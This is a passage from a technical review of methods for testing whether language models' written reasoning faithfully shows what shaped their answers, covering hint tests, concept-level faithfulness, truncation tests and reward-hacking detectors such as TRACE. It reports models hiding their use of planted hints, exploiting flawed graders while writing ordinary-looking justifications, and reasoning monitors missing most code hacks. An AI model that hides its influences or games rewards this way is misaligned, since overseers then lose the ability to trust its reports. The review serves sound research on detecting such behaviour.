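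Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, using the six types of hint that Young later adapted. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, although later studies have not reproduced the DeepSeek figure. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, but Young found no consistent link between length and acknowledgment across the twelve newer models.

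In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, in settings where exploiting a hint earned the reward. Models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. Rewarding only the answers evidently does little to make a model describe how it reached them.

### Whether newer models still follow hints

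Anthropic later suggested that the test had stopped working on its models. In May 2025, it reported in the system card for Claude 4 (the report that accompanies a new model) that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. It concluded in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card that September that it no longer had a workable test of whether reasoning was faithful, because its best tests depended on models misbehaving in ways that recent ones rarely did.

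Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reran the test in July 2026 on thirty models, including ten Claude models, and found that all of them still followed hints. Newer Claude models followed wrong hints less than the older ones in Chen and colleagues' study, so Anthropic was right that the behavior had decreased. But the newer models still followed wrong hints much more often than "hardly at all" suggests.

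The choice of hint makes a large difference. A user's incorrect opinion had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. Grading code that appeared to have leaked into the prompt had a much larger effect, and so did black squares that marked the correct option in the worked examples but a wrong one in the real question. Sonnet 4.5 followed the squares on 24% of eligible questions. A tester who tried only the user's opinion could easily have concluded that the model had stopped following hints.

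An automated research system did most of the work on the replication's experiments, which people had designed, and the person in charge put the chance that all the basic conclusions were right at about 85%. Many recent models, including all the GPT and Gemini models in the study, show users only a summary of their reasoning. A summary may leave out an admission that is in the full text, so these models' acknowledgment rates are not directly comparable with those of models that show their full reasoning.

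### Hints that point to the right answer

Young's hints always pointed to a wrong option. *CRoS* also uses only wrong hints, and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, because a switch from right to wrong is easier to attribute to the hint than to the model's own errors. This is a sensible way to establish influence, but it leaves out the cases in which a shortcut is hardest to notice. Anyone who checks the answers can find the errors caused by wrong hints. If a correct hint leads the model to the right answer, its explanation may also be correct, and a reader could learn that the model needed the hint only from an admission in its reasoning.

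Redwood found that all thirty models acknowledged the hint less often when it was right than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Two problems might have exaggerated the gap.

The first concerns the judge's rule, which counted an admission only if the reasoning both mentioned the hint and depended on it. When the hint is correct, a model may mention it and also give a valid argument for the answer, so the judge has to guess whether the argument would have been enough on its own. When Redwood counted any mention of the hint, the median gap fell to 21 points, but every model still had one.

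The other problem is that a model can switch to the right answer only on questions it first got wrong, and it may get some of those right on a second attempt without a hint. When Redwood asked such questions again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% right and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Chen and colleagues' correction doesn't handle this well, because it assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the options, while these concentrate on the correct one. Redwood therefore asked each question five times without a hint and removed any that the model got right at least once, which was about 41% of the questions. The median gap was then 19 points, and all thirty models again showed a gap.

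Redwood reported these checks separately, so a gap corrected for both problems at once could be smaller than 19 points. Still, the difference goes in the same direction in every model, which is unlikely to be an accident. Young also cites an independent study by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

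One possible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to mention. Dhoot and colleagues saw this in an intermediate training version of the open model OLMo-3. The model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the planted answer was different, and then described switching to the planted answer. A right hint may produce no such conflict, particularly if the model had no firm answer of its own. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

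The samples for right hints are small because good models make few mistakes. If a model gets 95% of 500 questions right, a right hint can change its answer on only the other 25. If it follows half of those hints, the acknowledgment rate is calculated from 12 or 13 cases, and one case moves it by about eight points. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Redwood had 14 to 63 eligible questions for each model except Sonnet 4.5, for which it had 238 from a larger pool. On the science test, it had 11 to 83 per model. Differences between individual models on right hints therefore mean little, and future tests will need much harder questions.

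### Edits to ordinary text

Few shortcuts in real use resemble a prompt that includes a Stanford professor's answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) test ordinary words the same way. They insert a word or phrase into the input and look for insertions that change the model's answer. They count the explanation for the new answer as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the inserted text.

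*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The tester then adds that Jordan stayed late "secretly", and the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy. If the explanation still describes Jordan as generous, it leaves out what changed the answer.

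If a test counts only the insertions that change the answer, a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, since it then mentions every inserted word. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *The Probabilities Also Matter* by also counting insertions that make little difference. For every insertion, they measure how far the model's answer probabilities move and whether the explanation mentions the insertion, then correlate the two across the dataset. A model that mentions every insertion gets no credit, because its mentions don't depend on how much each insertion moved the probabilities. Like the log-odds shift for counterfactual pairs, this measure also picks up effects too small to change the answer.

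A simpler version of the correlation records influence only as yes or no. It uses four counts:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | a | b |
| Insertion did not change the answer | c | d |

φ = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

Suppose half of 100 insertions change each model's answer. Model A mentions 40 of the 50 insertions that changed its answer and 40 of the 50 that didn't, so its acknowledgment rate is 80% but its φ is zero. Model B mentions 30 of the insertions that changed its answer and 5 of those that didn't, which gives it an acknowledgment rate of 60% and a φ of 0.52. Model B's explanations are much more informative about what changed its answers. The hint test leaves out insertions that don't change the answer, so a high acknowledgment rate may partly reflect a habit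 of mentioning everything in the prompt.

These tests can also wrongly find that an explanation left something out. Cheah and colleagues' program searches for forms of the inserted word, so it would miss an explanation that said Jordan "hid what he was doing". An insertion can also change the meaning of the whole sentence, and an explanation might then reasonably describe the new situation without using the new word. Tests on models with known shortcuts can measure how well counterfactual edits distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

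### Causal concept faithfulness

Single words are often too small a unit, since explanations usually refer to broader features such as a person's age or experience. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure faithfulness at this level, which they call the level of concepts. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, proposes other values for each and rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time. Each concept then gets two scores:

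- The causal effect is the average distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after a change to the concept.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations, over the original and changed questions, that present the concept as a reason.

A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two scores across its concepts. It runs from 1, when explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence, to −1, when they cite the least influential concepts most.

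In their main example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with some good qualities. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now candidate A, 70% of the time. Its explanations for the first version cited traits or skills in 85% of trials and age in 62%, but no explanation for either version mentioned gender.

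For the distance, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Each new probability is multiplied by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the old one, and the results are added up:

causal effect of gender = 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) = 0.69 − 0.27 = 0.42

The example doesn't include changes to age or traits, so suppose that their causal effects were 0.05 and 0.10:

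| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.42 | 0% |
| Age | 0.05 (invented) | 62% |
| Traits and skills | 0.10 (invented) | 85% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.93. The concept that mattered most never appears in the explanations, and the other two appear often. If gender had appeared in 90% of the explanations, age in 10% and traits in 20%, the correlation would have been almost exactly 1.

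A correlation over three concepts is very unstable, and most questions contain only a few. Matton and colleagues therefore estimate the scores for a whole dataset together, using a statistical model that assumes related concepts have effects of similar size. Even with this method, correlation ignores scale, so a model could get a high score by mentioning gender in 3% of its explanations and every other concept in fewer. Someone reading any one explanation would almost certainly not learn that gender mattered.

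They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions designed to bring out social bias and on medical questions. On the social bias questions, some explanations hid the influence of stereotypes, as earlier work had found. Explanations also hid the influence of the models' safety measures, which nobody had reported for these questions. On the medical questions, explanations included misleading claims about which evidence had affected the models' decisions.

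The main advantage over the hint test, as the discovery about safety measures suggests, is that experimenters don't have to suspect a particular cue, because the second model lists everything it finds in the question. The method can still miss cues that aren't recognizable concepts, such as the length of the text or the order of the options. It also depends on rewrites that change only one thing.

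The two kinds of metric can also move in opposite directions after the same change. Luo and colleagues gave two small models questions with hints and tried adding an instruction to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the instruction cut the acknowledgment rate from 0.23 to 0.02, which suggests less honest explanations, but it raised the causal concept score from 0.27 to 0.48. Gemma-4-12B showed the same pattern. The instruction probably stopped many of the hints from working. That improves the concept score, since a hint with no effect needs no mention, whereas the acknowledgment rate covers only the hints that still worked. The estimates are rough, but they are a good reason to report how often hints work alongside the acknowledgment rate.

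### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Cheah and colleagues turned the yes-or-no correlation into a training method for two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They first tested whether the models could learn to recognize influences on their own answers. They gave each model pairs of questions, with and without an inserted word, and trained it to predict whether the word had changed its answer. On new examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen.

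Learning to detect an influence did not make the models' explanations more faithful. When asked to explain an answer, the models trained this way often gave a generic statement that the word had made no difference.

The second method used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model if its explanation mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence. Half the examples were of each kind, so always mentioning the insertion would have earned no more than never mentioning it. For inserted words, φ reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen, and the gains carried over to other sets of questions. Cheah and colleagues also trained the models on hints about a user's or teacher's opinion and report higher scores, but these are hard to rely on because the paper gives the same pair of figures for both training methods.

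The improvement transferred poorly to other types of cue. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on opinions, but Qwen showed no such transfer. Training on opinions did not help either model with random words. This seriously limits the method's use for detecting shortcuts, because the cues that matter most are the ones nobody thought to include in training.

The researchers determined which insertions were influential only once, before training, and did not update these labels as the model changed. They note that part of the gain may therefore come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels. The model also wrote its explanations after the answer, in a separate step, so the results may not apply to a chain of thought written before the answer.

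Luo and colleagues change the model's input rather than the model. After the model answers, a second model removes from the question everything that the explanation did not cite as an influence, and the first model answers again. On the hint questions, this raised the causal concept score from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The acknowledgment rate automatically becomes 100%, because any hint that the explanation didn't mention has been removed and can't influence the new answer. If a cue should not affect the answer, removing it is arguably better than having the model acknowledge it. But the method relies on the second model to remove the right parts of the question, and on the first to cite the same concepts both times.

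### Omission or false account

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful when they don't mention the hint. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, and a few paragraphs of text can describe only some of them. An explanation may therefore leave out the hint and still correctly describe the reasoning it does cover.

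They tested this by generating 128 responses to each hinted question and estimating the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. If n responses switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance is:

1 − (ways to choose k responses from the n − c that don't mention it) ÷ (ways to choose k from all n)

With the professor hint, the rate for the small model Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% at 16 responses. The rate for the two small Llama models also rose but stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because a model that mentions the hint in some responses has not misrepresented its reasoning in the others by leaving it out.

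The conclusion doesn't follow from the rise, because the chance of at least one mention goes up with the number of attempts whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally, whatever the reason. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 responses would contain at least one mention 89% of the time. The rate barely rose for the small models when the hint came from data tags or black squares, and Zaman and Srivastava take this difference as support for their view. But the rate would also barely rise if each response had a near-zero chance of mentioning the hint.

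Their judge's errors add to the doubt. Only 36% of the responses it labeled as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. Each additional response gives such a judge another chance to report a mention that isn't there. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other analyses on a stricter set of cases and got the same results, but that doesn't show whether the repeated-sampling result would hold.

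Their other argument is about cause. They compared two ways in which a hint could raise the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = the change when the hint is in the question but the chain of thought comes from the run without it

indirect effect = the change when the question has no hint but the chain of thought comes from the run with it

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought did not mention the hint. The written reasoning therefore helped produce the answer and did not only justify it afterwards.

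This is good evidence that the text plays some part in the answer, but much weaker evidence that the explanation shows why the model answered as it did. If a professor's hint leads a model to collect arguments for B and ignore those for C, the arguments do move the model towards B, but a reader can't tell why they are one-sided. The explanation leaves out the hint, which anyone looking for shortcuts needs to know about, whether it affected the answer directly or through the text.

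Some omissions can also arguably be treated as false statements. As Matton and colleagues point out, an explanation that lists the reasons for a choice implies that nothing else mattered. An employer who reads that the nursing candidate won on skills and experience will conclude that gender played no role. The model never says so, but the employer is left with a false belief. This argument is strongest when the omitted factor was decisive, and weak for small influences, which are too numerous for any explanation to include.

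A way to test it is to see whether explanations mislead. Luo and colleagues had another model predict how the first would answer a related question, once from the original answer alone and once with the explanation as well. They then calculated:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

An explanation that is only incomplete should improve predictions slightly or not at all. For Gemma-4-12B, the gain was −0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.06), so the explanations made predictions worse. For example, a predictor that was right 60% of the time from the answer alone would be right about 52% of the time after reading the explanation. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gain was −0.08, but the interval included zero. Luo and colleagues used only questions on which a hint had already changed the answer, so explanations in general may be less misleading.

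## Tests that cut short or alter the written reasoning

A tester can also leave the question alone and change the written reasoning. If a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, deleting or falsifying part of that reasoning should change the answer. If the answer stays the same however much of the reasoning is deleted or falsified, the model probably reached it some other way, perhaps through a shortcut. The tester doesn't need to suspect a particular cue to run these tests, but an answer can also stay the same for reasons that don't involve a shortcut.

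### Four ways to damage a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In their example, the model writes that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that this equals 120, and that the final answer is 120.

| Test | What replaces the reasoning | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Only the first line, "5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5" | The missing lines contributed to the answer | The model could already answer at that point |
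| Adding mistakes | A false line, "1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 100", and a new continuation | The model uses what it has written | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
| Paraphrasing | The same steps in other words | The exact wording may have carried hidden information | The wording probably did not matter |
| Filler tokens | A row of dots | The content of the text mattered | The model could answer without the content |

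In the early-answering test, the experimenters cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer each time. In the added-mistake test, they had another model write a false version of one sentence, and the tested model continued from there. One question said that 30% of the imaginary Huhulians own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, so the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. If it had chosen 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6%, the test would have recorded no effect even though the mistake had changed the working. Multiple-choice options can therefore hide a model's dependence on its reasoning.

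The paraphrasing test checks whether a model hides information in its choice of words, and the filler test checks whether the benefit of written reasoning comes only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Paraphrasing left performance about the same, and filler dots did not raise accuracy above that of answering directly, so neither concern seemed to apply to the model tested. Pfau and colleagues have since shown that deliberate training can teach a model to use filler text for computation, so testers can't assume that the filler result holds for every model.

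Zaman and Srivastava instead replace the whole chain of thought with a single "..." as filler, and count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. When a question contains a hint, this test shows whether the model still gives the hinted answer without its written reasoning.

### What the answers showed

Lanham and colleagues ran most of these tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. To summarize early answering, they plotted how often the model gave the same answer as with its full reasoning against the share of reasoning it had kept. The area above this curve is zero if the answer never changes, and it grows the later the model settles on its answer. They calculated a similar area for added mistakes. Five of the eight sets show the range:

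| Questions | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

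The reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra questions but on fewer than 10% of the ARC Easy questions. A model can also depend heavily on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but improved accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

The model answered 96% of the ARC Easy questions correctly without writing any reasoning, most likely because it knew the science, so the low ARC Easy score isn't evidence of shortcuts. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after a decision can still be faithful. For example, someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can still explain correctly why it is.

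The comparison of model sizes used a metric that required less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Higher agreement was taken to mean less faithful reasoning. Agreement was lowest at 13 billion parameters and rose in larger models, which suggested that the most capable models write the least faithful reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in some other model families but doubted what the metric measured. Weak models often prefer one letter, such as A, whatever the question, and so agree with themselves for reasons unrelated to their reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, measured how often a model picked the same letter again, and divided by that rate:

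corrected score = share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning ÷ share with the same letter after shuffling

After this correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the scores, compared with 2.5% before. The link between accuracy and score is partly arithmetic, because a model that is right 95% of the time both with and without reasoning must give the same answer at least 90% of the time. The correction adds to the link, because an accurate model changes its letter to follow the right option when the options are shuffled. With four options, it repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time, so its score roughly quadruples, while the score of a model that always picks A doesn't change. The metric therefore can't support the conclusion that capable models explain themselves less faithfully, since they may just need less help from the reasoning to answer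 the questions.

### Dependence and honesty

An answer that depends on the written reasoning may still depend on the question directly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, a method for training more faithful models, call reasoning faithful only if the question affects the answer through the reasoning and in no other way. They test this with a pair of substitutions that Paul and colleagues introduced in 2024:

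- Keep the question and substitute reasoning that leads to another answer. The model's answer should change.
- Keep the reasoning and substitute another question. The answer should not change.

Passing both tests is not quite what a tester wants from a model. In the online shop example, suppose someone keeps the reasoning about a cracked lamp but replaces the complaint with a happy review of a kettle. A model that notices the mismatch and answers "satisfied" fails the second test, even though it is sensible to check the reasoning against the review. A model can also pass both tests and still hide a cue. For example, a professor's hint may lead it to write one-sided arguments and affect its answer only through them.

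The LessWrong post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports a general objection from the blogger nostalgebraist that causal dependence of the answer on the written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. The post also describes work by Gao (2023) in which some GPT models still solved arithmetic word problems after he changed a number in an intermediate step by up to 3. Those models may have ignored their written reasoning, or they may have used it and detected the error.

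*CASE* trains a model to follow its written reasoning and then blocks the answer from drawing directly on the question. Its combined faithfulness scores were on average 37% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best competing methods. The method makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning, but it does not make the model mention a cue that shaped that reasoning. Its training data includes questions with misleading cues, but pairs them with reasoning that a strong language model wrote for the same questions without the cues.

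### Removing the knowledge behind a step

A model can still use knowledge that a tester has deleted from its written reasoning. If the tester cuts Pythagoras's theorem out of the solution to the triangle problem, the model may still apply it without writing it down. Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore change the model instead of the text. According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they alter the model's parameters to make it unlearn the knowledge used in a reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes.

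If the answer changes after unlearning, this suggests that the model relied on the targeted knowledge, whether or not it needed to write it down. That matters more to a reader than whether the model needed the written sentence. But unlearning can also damage related knowledge, and that damage may be what changed the answer. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorized that a 5-12-13 triangle has a perimeter of 30, or the unlearning may have failed.

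Tutek and colleagues include only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, to avoid confusing the improvement from reasoning with faithfulness. But this excludes questions where writing out the reasoning changed the answer, so the results don't measure how faithful the reasoning is where it matters most.

### Where the answer is written

Many studies falsify different parts of a solution to find out which steps matter. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows that such studies can instead measure where the final answer is written. Worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". A model given the solution and asked for an answer can copy that line.

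Garcia falsified one third of each solution at a time, for instance by swapping plus and minus or raising numbers by one. He then removed only the answer line and repeated the test. The small model Qwen 2.5-3B gave these results, from 100 solutions with the line and 300 without it:

| What Garcia falsified | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 96% |
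| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Falsifying the last third of the reasoning lowered the score by 76 points with the answer line in place, but by only 4 points without it. Without the line, the middle third mattered most, though only by a small margin. A tester who kept the line could easily have concluded that the important computation happens at the end.

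In a further experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line independently:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

His conclusion that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning holds when the line is correct, since bad reasoning then lowers accuracy by only 5 points. But when the line is wrong, good reasoning raises accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the reasoning does affect the model's answers.

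The effect depends on the wrong answer's position and the model's size. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer at the end of the reasoning 59% of the time, but only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. When the final line was worded more strongly, the model followed the wrong answer every time. Qwen 2.5-32B followed the ordinary wrong line in 1% of cases, and removing the line made almost no difference. Garcia didn't test any larger models, so this problem may mainly affect studies of small ones.

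He also checked whether the small models' answers were fixed before they wrote the reasoning. When he stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after the first step of its own solution, it was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% at the end. The model evidently needed the steps to work out the answer, even though it could later copy an answer line without using them. Testing how a model reads a finished solution may therefore be poor evidence of how it would write one.

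Garcia proposes three controls for studies of this kind:

- Ask the question without any reasoning, and go on only if the reasoning clearly improves accuracy. Otherwise the model may not be using it at all.
- Record where each solution states its final answer.
- Falsify the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

He recommends repeating the test with the answer line removed if solutions always state the answer in the same place. The replacement text needs checking too, because one of his placeholders, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", made Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

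Lanham and colleagues' early-answering results may have the same problem, because the solutions shown in their paper end by naming the correct option. Cutting the last sentence removes that statement along with any reasoning in it. Their added-mistakes test is less vulnerable to this problem because the model writes a new ending after the mistake, so a different answer line is a result of the mistake.

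### TRACE

Early answering can also be used in reverse, by treating an answer that arrives suspiciously soon as a warning sign. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* with TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), a method for detecting reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward through a flaw in the task or the marking. Reward hacking is difficult to detect when the model writes an ordinary-looking solution and never mentions the flaw.

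Their premise is that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the problem. A model that does so should be able to earn the reward after very little of its reasoning, however long the full text is. TRACE measures this as follows:

1. The model writes its full chain of thought and an answer.
2. The tester cuts the reasoning at several points and adds a marker that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer.
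3. At each point, the tester estimates the expected reward. In math, this is the share of five sampled answers that earn it. In code, it is usually the share of test cases that a single program passes.
4. The tester plots expected reward against the share of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. The response counts as a hack if its score is above the average score of the same model before training.

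Suppose a tester cuts two responses at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% (the rewards are invented):

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.325 |

The area is the sum of the four intervals' average heights, multiplied by their width of 0.25. For response A, the heights are 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, which add up to 3.70 and give an area of 0.925. For response B, they are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.75, which add up to 1.30 and give an area of 0.325. If the untrained model averaged 0.40, the tester would flag A and pass B. Checking only the final answers would not distinguish them, because both responses end with full reward.

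TRACE uses reward rather than agreement with the final answer, which matters for some flaws. If the marking program accepts any negative number, a model may give −3 at one cut and −50 at another. TRACE detects that both answers earn the reward even though they don't match.

### How well TRACE found planted flaws

Wang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on tasks with deliberate flaws:

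| | Flaw in the prompt | Flaw in the marking |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer appears as the problem's ID number | Any negative number counts as correct |
| Code | The prompt includes a solution | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

To find out which responses exploited a flaw in the prompt, they gave the model a wrong hint. If it then failed, they labeled its original response a hack. For flaws in the marking program, they marked the same response again with a corrected program. These labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the reasoning, which is a considerable strength. The wrong-hint label can be mistaken, though, because a wrong ID number could mislead a model that would have solved the problem without any number, and its original response would then count as a hack.

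They compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that reads the chain of thought and looks for signs of exploitation. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are really hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags). In one setting, the experimenters trained Qwen2.5-3B on prompts that all contained the flaw and then tested it on prompts with and without it:

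| | TRACE | Reading monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Code | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The monitor missed almost every hack in code, where the reasoning read like a normal justification of the program. In math, it relied mostly on logical errors in the text. One model counting triangles in a cube first reached a wrong number, then appeared to correct itself and gave the number in the prompt. When the experimenters cut its reasoning off early, it already gave the number in the prompt.

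An F1 of 0.6 is still modest. A detector with precision and recall both at 0.6 misses 40% of hacks, and 40% of its warnings are false. F1 also depends on how common hacks are. If half of all responses were hacks, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, so the monitor's 0.7 in math may be little better than flagging every response.

Many of the honest responses in this setting came from prompts without the flaw, so a detector could do well partly by detecting whether the prompt contained the answer. In another comparison, models trained with and without the flaw received the same flawed prompts, which avoids this problem, and TRACE still clearly outperformed the monitor. TRACE also exceeded an F1 of 0.8 when only a quarter of the training problems had the answer as their ID number, which is closer to how such a flaw might arise by accident.

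In that mixed setting, the experimenters also sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the ID number, but it did not when the groups were based on the monitor's labels. This is a promising way to find an unknown cue, although a real one may be harder to describe than an answer in the prompt.

### Commitment without a reward

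TRACE requires a program that can mark answers, which testers often don't have. Two studies from 2026 instead measure how early a model commits to its own answer.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, cut the model's reasoning every 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and make the model answer five times at each cut. They record the first cut at which at least four of the five answers match the model's final answer. The latency is the share of the full reasoning that comes before that cut.

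Shen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B 50 GSM8K problems, once normally and once with the line "Hint: the answer is X" added. The median latency was 73% without the hint and 3% with it. The model committed earlier with the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs. The AUROC, here the chance that a random unhinted response commits later than a random hinted one, was 0.878. They had originally expected honest reasoning to show visible backtracking, with the model moving away from its eventual answer and then returning to it. Measuring backtracking did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.520.

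These results show that a hint leads the model to commit to an answer early, but not that the model used the hint as a shortcut. The hint was still in the prompt when the experimenters forced the early answers, so the model could read it out. It might have solved the problem properly if they had let it continue. It had also solved 40 of the 50 problems without the hint. When Shen and colleagues looked only at the pairs in which both answers were correct, where the model needed the hint least, the AUROC rose to 0.931.

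*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as shortcut reasoning only if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. Under this rule, none of Shen and colleagues' most clearly separated pairs would contain a shortcut. The two studies agree that hints make models commit to an answer earlier, but they disagree about which responses a detector should catch, so their scores are not comparable.

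Zhang and colleagues measure commitment from probabilities instead of sampled answers. After each reasoning step, they add a marker that opens the answer and look at the model's probabilities p for the next token. They then calculate the entropy, which is low when the model strongly favors one token:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If four possible tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.17. Low entropy early in the reasoning suggests that the model has already committed to an answer. The method, called ConfLens, takes the area under the curve of negative entropy, much as TRACE does with reward. It needs only one calculation per step and was roughly 10 to 18 times as fast as TRACE with eight samples per cut. But it measures entropy only at the answer's first token, and the rest of a long answer may still be undecided.

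They tested three sources of shortcuts on math problems and on questions about what a piece of code does. One was the familiar line about a Stanford professor, given to a model without special training. For the others, they trained models on prompts that contained the answer without comment, or with marking that accepted wrong answers with a certain feature, such as any multiple of 5 in math. The F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B were:

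| Task and source of shortcut | Reading monitor (GPT-4o) | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, professor's hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Math, answer in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Math, faulty marking | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, answer in the prompt | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, faulty marking | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Both commitment methods did much better on models trained to exploit a flaw than on the untrained model with the professor's hint. In code, they did no better than the reading monitor on that hint. This is a serious limitation, because a model that picks up a cue without being trained to is probably closer to ordinary use than one trained until it exploits a single flaw almost every time. Zhang and colleagues also used labeled examples to choose the cut-off for flagging responses, and a tester looking for an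 unknown shortcut won't have these.

Zhang and colleagues also asked models how likely their answers were to pass. Models often reported less confidence when taking shortcuts, which the researchers interpret as the models concealing their ability. A simpler explanation is that the models may have good reason to be less confident, since shortcut responses, by definition, come from problems they get wrong without help.

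### Whether shortcuts take less effort

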